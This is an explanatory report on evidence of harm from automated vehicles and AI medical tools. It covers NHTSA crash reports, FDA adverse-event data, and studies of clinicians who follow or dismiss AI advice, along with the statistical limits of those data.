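NHTSA staff presented two analyses of the reports in early 2026. Both cover the same 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Analysts used the narratives and coded data to assign each crash a type. They also recorded what the automated vehicle was doing before the crash, whether it had a safety operator, and whether the system was still on at impact.

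In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) grouped the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles by type. Of these, 31 percent were rear-end collisions, 21 percent were angled or sideswipe collisions between vehicles going the same way, and 20 percent were in a mixed group, mostly backing crashes. The other vehicle struck the automated one in 97 percent of the rear-end collisions and 94 percent of the same-direction sideswipes. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of crashes that happened with the automated driving system on.

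These figures suggest that other drivers made most of the mistakes, but they don't rule out the software as a contributing cause. A car that brakes without good reason or stops in a bad place is more likely to be hit. NHTSA accepted in its May notice that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary.

In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) examined the role people played in the same crashes, and stated that the results were descriptive and made no safety claims. The share of light-vehicle crashes with no safety operator on board rose from 5 percent in the second half of 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025. Most recent reports therefore involve driverless vehicles and provide little evidence of how well people supervise automated ones.

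The counts in the two presentations do allow a rough comparison. The table below combines rear-end collisions and same-direction sideswipes.

| Control at impact | Crashes | Automated vehicle struck the other |
|---|---|---|
| No operator on board | 504 | 14 (3%) |
| Operator on board, system driving | 186 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Operator had deliberately taken over | 45 | 14 (31%) |

Operators take over when something is already going wrong, so the crashes that follow start from more dangerous situations and don't establish that taking over makes matters worse. Some operators may have acted too late to undo an error by the software, and others may have made an error of their own. Either way, a count limited to crashes with the software still driving would miss many of those in which the test vehicle hit something, which is a good argument for the 30-second window.

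The table also makes Avride's crashes look unusual. Over four years, companies reported only one rear-end collision or same-direction sideswipe in which a supervised vehicle struck another vehicle while its own system was still driving. Within a few months, NHTSA had videos of several Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles. This pattern is a reason for concern even without a crash rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tried to use the reports to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), IIHS wrote that it had to discard 25 percent of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. Of the rest, 78 percent were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police, which leaves about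 one record in six. Comparing the raw reports with police statistics therefore makes automated vehicles look much worse than they are.

### From a count to a rate

Light-vehicle crashes in the NHTSA data rose from 65 in the second half of 2021 to 434 in the first half of 2025. Espeland linked the increase in driverless crashes to growing mileage. Separating risk from mileage requires a crash rate per mile and an estimate of how much the count could vary by chance.

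The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet should expect $\lambda$ crashes over a certain amount of driving, the probability of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For Avride, $k$ is 16. The lower end of the 95 percent interval is about 9, the value of $\lambda$ at which 16 or more crashes would have a 2.5 percent probability. The upper end is about 26, the value at which 16 or fewer would have that probability. The 16 crashes are compatible with an underlying average of about 9 to 26 over the same driving. Using 21 incidents instead gives an interval of about 13 to 32. The single injury gives an interval of about 0.03 to 5.6, which is too wide to be of much use.

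The missing mileage matters more than the disagreement over the count. The interval is 9 to 26 crashes per million miles if Avride's cars drove one million miles in the period, and 0.9 to 2.6 if they drove ten million. The model's assumptions are doubtful here too, since Avride changed its software during the period and NHTSA selected these crashes because they looked bad.

Small counts also make it hard to check Avride's claim of a falling crash rate. Suppose the 16 crashes had come in two periods of equal mileage, ten in the first and six in the second. The crash rate would have fallen by 40 percent, but even with no change in risk, chance would put at least ten of the 16 crashes in the first period about 23 percent of the time.

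### What a record without deaths can prove

None of the 16 Avride crashes killed anyone. To see how much a record like this proves, suppose that a fleet has a true rate of $r$ deaths per mile and drives $N$ miles. Under the Poisson model, the probability of no deaths is $e^{-rN}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

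$$e^{-rN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad rN = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Under the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on an event's rate is about $3/N$ per mile after $N$ miles without one. One million miles without a death therefore only rules out rates above about three deaths per million miles. That upper bound is roughly 300 times the rate for ordinary traffic, which NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimated at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026.

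To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet would need

$$N \approx \frac{3}{1.02 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 294 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 200 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take about 29 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as ordinary traffic would have a 5 percent chance of driving 294 million miles without a death, and a fleet with half the risk would have about a 22 percent chance. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

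The human figure is a crude benchmark because it covers all roads and all kinds of vehicle, including motorcycles. According to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transportation research group TRIP, motorcyclists accounted for 16 percent of US road deaths in 2025 but less than 1 percent of miles traveled. A fleet of cars that operates in parts of Dallas and Austin should be compared with people driving cars on the same streets.

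Researchers can reach an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as injuries or air bag deployments. If human drivers have a type of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one is enough to bring the upper bound on a test fleet's rate down to the human rate. The IIHS asked NHTSA to make such comparisons practical by requiring each company to report its monthly mileage by location and by aligning the crash categories with those the police use.

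## Injury reports on AI medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must report injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but as with NHTSA's crash reports, the public cannot see how often people use the products. The injury reports matter all the more because few AI devices undergo trials that measure patients' health, so some harms may be discovered only after a device is on sale. The FDA has authorized about 1,600 AI devices, according to Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies of every device authorized by December 2025 and found that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to the hospital. Most manufacturers don't have to test an AI device on patients and can point instead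 to an older device without AI, according to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

### How the database works

The FDA has long published the reports in its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The table, based on that source, shows who must report what, and to whom.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure if it recurred |
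|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary |
| Clinician, patient or consumer | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

A company or hospital must report a death or injury once it learns something that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to the harm. Unlike NHTSA's rule for self-driving cars, this duty depends on suspicion, so a patient's injury goes unreported if nobody suspects the device.

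A report gives the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), the device's name, and codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. It also includes a written account, often with the manufacturer's comments, and may record whether the manufacturer examined the device. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before publishing the report.

These reports don't establish that the devices caused harm. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that reports can be inaccurate, that often nobody has verified the device's role, and that filing a report is not an admission of fault. The agency warns against using the reports to calculate how often events happen, compare devices or judge changes over time, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use a device. The agency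 also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident.

### What the published analyses found

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, up to August 2024. They found reports or notices for only 77 of the devices, 52 of them in MAUDE. They sorted the problems using an international list of 27 codes. For the MAUDE reports they used the database's existing codes, while two researchers independently coded the European notices. Software problems affected 38 devices, problems of use 31, and wrong or unexpected output 26, and a device could have more than one kind of problem. Problems of use aren't necessarily the user's fault, since a confusing design can also lead people to use a device wrongly.

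Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. After adjustment for other features, devices with reported use problems had about 3.3 times the recall rate of those without, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7. Twenty-two of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice. Even allowing for some failed matches on product names, anyone watching only reports and notices would have had no warning about many of the recalled devices.

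Most reports describe malfunctions rather than injuries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 reports on 36 devices, of which 30 described injuries and one described a death, together about 6 percent. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found 84 injuries and two deaths, together about 9 percent. These are shares of reports, not of patients, so they don't measure how risky the devices are. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting.

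The labels on the reports can also be misleading. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the monitor was involved. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The report was filed as an injury, although the company traced the error to one of its analysts, not its software. Babic and colleagues consider this a misclassification. But the product as a whole gave the patient a wrong result, and a safety assessment should include the people who help produce its output.

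Missing details make it harder to check such cases. Of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, 73 percent lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. None of the reports they studied included the location of the event.

An older study, publicized in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, most clearly separates faults in the device from problems with its use. The researchers read 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 and classified each by its consequences and main cause. They attributed 248 reports (93 percent) to the device and 18 (7 percent) to its use. However, 10 of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. Most device problems involved the data going into the algorithm, such as a scan that stopped halfway, and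 only 25 reports were mainly about an error by the algorithm. More than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because staff had to repeat a scan. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports, so these proportions may not hold for other kinds of AI.

Reuters found a similar pattern in 1,401 more recent reports on AI devices, from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many reports about AI devices may therefore have little to do with AI, but the person filing a report often can't tell whether AI was involved. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to how data was displayed,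 but declined to explain every case in full.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Its role is advisory, but a surgeon who relies on the display may have no easy way to check it. The system had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

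According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

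Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting records confidential. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, performed both operations, which makes it hard to separate the system's contribution from his.

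Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. The quoted statement is too strong as a general description of the database, because the duty to report requires a reasonable suspicion about the device, not just its presence. Such a suspicion does not prove that the device caused the injury.

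The rise in reports looks dramatic, from about 2.7 a year to at least 25, or roughly ninefold. To see why it is weak evidence, suppose that surgeons use a device in $n$ operations a year, that each operation has a probability $p$ of a reportable event, and that somebody reports a fraction $q$ of those events. The expected number of reports per year is

$$R = n \times p \times q$$

A ninefold rise in $R$ could mean that $p$ rose ninefold, or that surgeons performed three times as many operations and reported three times as large a share of the problems, with no change in risk. A new AI feature, or a lawsuit about one, might well make people more likely to report. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise in total reports, but it is harder to dismiss for injuries, because only one was reported before the change. If the number of operations per year, the reporting rate and the risk had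 all stayed the same, the probability of a split of 11 injuries as lopsided as one before and ten after would be about 2 percent. If the number of operations per year had doubled instead, it would be about 15 percent.

Even a real increase in risk would not show that the AI was responsible, because Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system in the same period. Most of the injury reports also concern the position of the instruments, which any navigation system tracks, with or without AI. Better evidence would include the number of operations with each version of the software, and logs of what the screen showed and whether the AI features were on. The reports still justify an investigation, because many describe the same failure and it could plausibly cause these injuries.

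### Errors that nobody reports

Wrong advice leads to a report only if someone discovers that it was wrong. Suppose software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient is diagnosed with cancer a year later. The doctors may assume the tumor was too small to see on the first scan. The more convincing the wrong advice was, the less likely anyone is to suspect it, so automation bias can both contribute to an injury and keep it out of the database.

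The Macquarie researchers found some cases in which users did discover the error. Consumers reported that their home heart monitors had shown a "normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack, and some had delayed seeking care because of it. The monitors were not designed to detect heart attacks, so they had not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Users learned that the reassurance was misplaced only because heart attacks rarely go unnoticed for long.

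Other errors are invisible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same figure for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no individual report would show this. Finding such errors requires clinical studies or routine monitoring of results. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in the data or in the patients on whom a device is used. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it without telling the manufacturer.

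The reporting duties apply only to medical devices on the market, so they don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as one, even if a doctor consults it about a patient. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, ranked AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI chose to test widely available chatbots that patients and health professionals use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

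Even reports on regulated AI devices are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of several countries' databases in which researchers had to screen reports by hand, because the standard device names have no codes for AI. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices but acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

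### Responses in 2026

In March, the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the launch did not change what companies must report. The firm expects the public to gain access to device reports going back to 1986, along with tools for charting them. Public access would make comparisons like the one for TruDi easier to draw, but no more reliable. The FDA also has fewer specialists to interpret the reports. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in early 2025. The health department said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices.

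In August, ECRI extended its reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, and asked health care providers across the country to contribute. The network accepts reports on AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can fill some of the gaps in the FDA's data. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* also describes ECRI's survey of 124 managers responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. The sample is small. Both the survey and the network miss errors that nobody notices, and the network also depends on people choosing to report the errors they find.

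Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body that advises the government, published its recommendations on September 10. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives the reaction of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneworth, welcomed the Commission's call for oversight throughout a product's life, with clear accountability and a commitment to learning. She said that patients and staff need easy ways to raise concerns and share their experiences. She also supported a recommendation that the device regulator advise manufacturers on *human factors* (how people actually use a product) during design and testing. The Macquarie findings support this priority, since problems with how people used devices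 were rare in the reports but much more likely than other problems to harm patients.

The investigations body has also begun to examine hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, which listens to conversations between staff and patients and drafts the medical notes. A draft that leaves out an allergy could mislead the next doctor without anyone realizing that software wrote it. Investigators could look for such errors by comparing notes with recordings instead of waiting for someone to report an injury.

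## Studies of clinical advice and of how people act on it

Researchers can look for unreported errors by comparing a tool's output with what later happened to patients, or by giving clinicians advice they know is wrong. Unlike injury reports, these studies also count the cases in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate how often something does. But most measure wrong answers rather than injuries to patients.

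### The Epic sepsis alert

The first version of Epic's sepsis model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before any independent evaluation, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. In 2021, the Michigan researchers published their evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They judged the model by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The paper reported an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review.

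The model raised an alert in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospital stays, or 18 percent, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 843 of the stays it flagged, about one in eight, involved sepsis. In 183 of those 843, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so these are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

Part of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied only on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. An alert that sounds after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may look like a correct prediction, but it comes too late to be useful.

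Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran silently at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

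The new version also raises many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The 40 percent it missed follows from that choice, so it isn't comparable with the 67 percent from 2021. At that threshold, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at the site with the highest AUC, most alerts were false, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged about 11 of them. It also flagged about 4 percent of the other 982, or 39 people. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. People who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, which is the opposite of automation bias.

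The threshold score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30 percent of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. The model cannot score such patients reliably, so staff should not be reassured by the lack of an alert.

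### From a missed case to an injury

Researchers can count missed cases from the scores and the later diagnoses, but to prove harm they would also have to know how the patient would have fared if the alert had sounded. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. As an illustration, suppose that this is a relative increase, that promptly treated patients have a 10 percent risk of death, and that a missing alert delays treatment by three hours. The risk becomes

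$$0.10 \times 1.04^3 \approx 0.112$$

Of 80 such patients, about nine would die instead of eight, and no one could tell from their records which death was the extra one. The 4 percent figure is uncertain because patients treated quickly may differ in other ways from those treated late.

The data may omit some of the worst cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated would not count as a missed case. The researchers note this limit and say their study was not designed to measure deaths. The best way to find out whether an alert prevents or causes deaths is to assign it at random and compare patients' outcomes.

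### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can isolate how advice affects decisions. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the clearest of its kind, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

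| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

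In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays without advice, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Compared with their first answers, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

Language models can also back their advice with reasons and sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and citations. The model's errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

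In 48 of these decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought that at least one citation supported the model, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought that none did, they gave it up in 2 of 25. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so part of the difference may arise because physicians who already found the model's answer plausible read its sources more generously. Still, a citation that only appears to support a wrong answer is a hazard, because a careful doctor would check the sources and could be misled by them.

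Explaining an AI system's advice improved clinicians' accuracy in one study but did not protect them from biased advice in another. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, while a bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five made no statistically significant difference. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases if they had seen a ranked list, but in only about 25 to 31 percent if they had seen a bare diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. These figures overstate how often radiologists followed the advice, since some would have made the same mistake unaided. The model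 also made different errors in each format, so the percentages are based on different cases. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. The results may differ because a doctor can find a false step in a written argument, while a highlighted patch of an image shows which area influenced the software's conclusion but not why.

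How much damage wrong advice does in practice depends on two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful switch}) = P(\text{advice wrong}) \times P(\text{right answer abandoned} \mid \text{advice wrong})$$

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 percent). It led pathologists into an error in 12 of those 120, or 0.2 percent of all observations. If the software had been wrong 30 percent of the time, as in the mammography experiment, and pathologists had followed its errors just as often, they would have been led into an error in 3 percent of all observations. Results from experiments with planted errors are therefore evidence of how often people follow wrong advice, and can't be read as accident rates. How often people follow wrong advice may also depend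 on how often the software is wrong, because people tend to check software less carefully when it is usually right (automation complacency).

A tool can also worsen more decisions than it improves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25. AI advice changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 38 times from right to wrong. Such changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

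### Trusting silence

Most mistakes in the mammography and dermatology experiments were *errors of commission*, in which someone follows bad advice. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are harder to study because the system leaves no recommendation on record.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it tested the same readers on the same cancers in both conditions, so it shows that with the AI they overlooked tumors they could find unaided.

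Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested both kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Some of them work for Sonio, which makes the software. With its help, 13 physicians detected 88.5 percent of abnormal findings instead of 54.2 percent, and they raised fewer false alarms. When the software was wrong, they agreed with 70 percent of its misses and about three-quarters of its false alarms. Without any software, though, the physicians overlooked nearly half of all abnormal findings, and the images the software missed were probably difficult for everyone, so the 70 percent figure alone doesn't measure misplaced trust.

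People also dismiss good advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the human second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, including 13 in which the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the reader rejected the mark. A person who can overrule the software may remove some of its errors and add others.

### Trials in which advice helped

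The best evidence on omissions in real patients comes from a trial in which the AI helped. Sánchez reports that the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the AI reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. *Interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and include tumors that the first screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is reasonably strong evidence that the program did not detect the extra cancers by overlooking others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of tumors that would never have caused harm.

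Tests of general diagnostic advice have had less clear results. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little.

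Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tests such advice on patients. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback on a visit only when the clinician asked for it. The January 2025 version checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a red alert if something looks seriously wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

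*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians had an AI decision support tool. The study randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed both groups' patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the group with the tool.

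Expert reviewers gave better ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers were judging notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this finding in its headline, although the trial's main measure, treatment failure, did not improve significantly.

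The researchers recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no attributable harm in 4,693 patients rules out only a rate above about one in 1,560, and only if the reviewers would have recognized such a harm. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospitalizations would take more than 100,000 patients.

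The trial's most useful evidence on human checks is an expert panel's review of 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts, and of how clinicians responded to them. The panel rated 918 pieces as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the other 40 as neutral. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision to follow or depart from the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these decisions involved advice that the panel had rated safe and appropriate, since only 82 pieces were rated neutral or worse. The clinicians did not follow the software blindly, but they also did not reliably separate good advice from bad.

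Simulations can test diagnostic AI much faster. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) used simulated cases. Such a study can provide good evidence of diagnostic ability, but a simulated patient cannot get worse during a delay or bleed after an unnecessary biopsy, so a simulation can count wrong diagnoses but not injuries.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch the software's errors only if they can still do the work without it. Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence on this in 2025, from four Polish colonoscopy centers that had introduced AI to mark possible *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. If the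 fall is real, about one patient in 17 left an unassisted procedure with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on the AI partly caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against attributing the result to AI alone, since other factors may have influenced the findings. The study compared two periods and was not randomized, so the patients, the season or the pace of work may also have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a gastroenterology journal, cites a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such AI may learn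 from it.

Even if the loss of skill is real, it would not make the AI harmful overall. In a separate randomized trial that Sánchez cites, similar software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a larger change than the fall in Poland. Patients would be worse off mainly when the software was unavailable, or when it missed something and the doctor was no longer looking as carefully.

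### When a human check counts as a safeguard

The clinicians in these studies caught some of the software's errors, so a human check has some value, though how much depends on the task. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient may take as much thought as reaching one independently. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI has helped more with finding tumors than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested it directly. A human check catches missed alerts only if someone examines the unflagged patients as carefully as they would without the tool, which may use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

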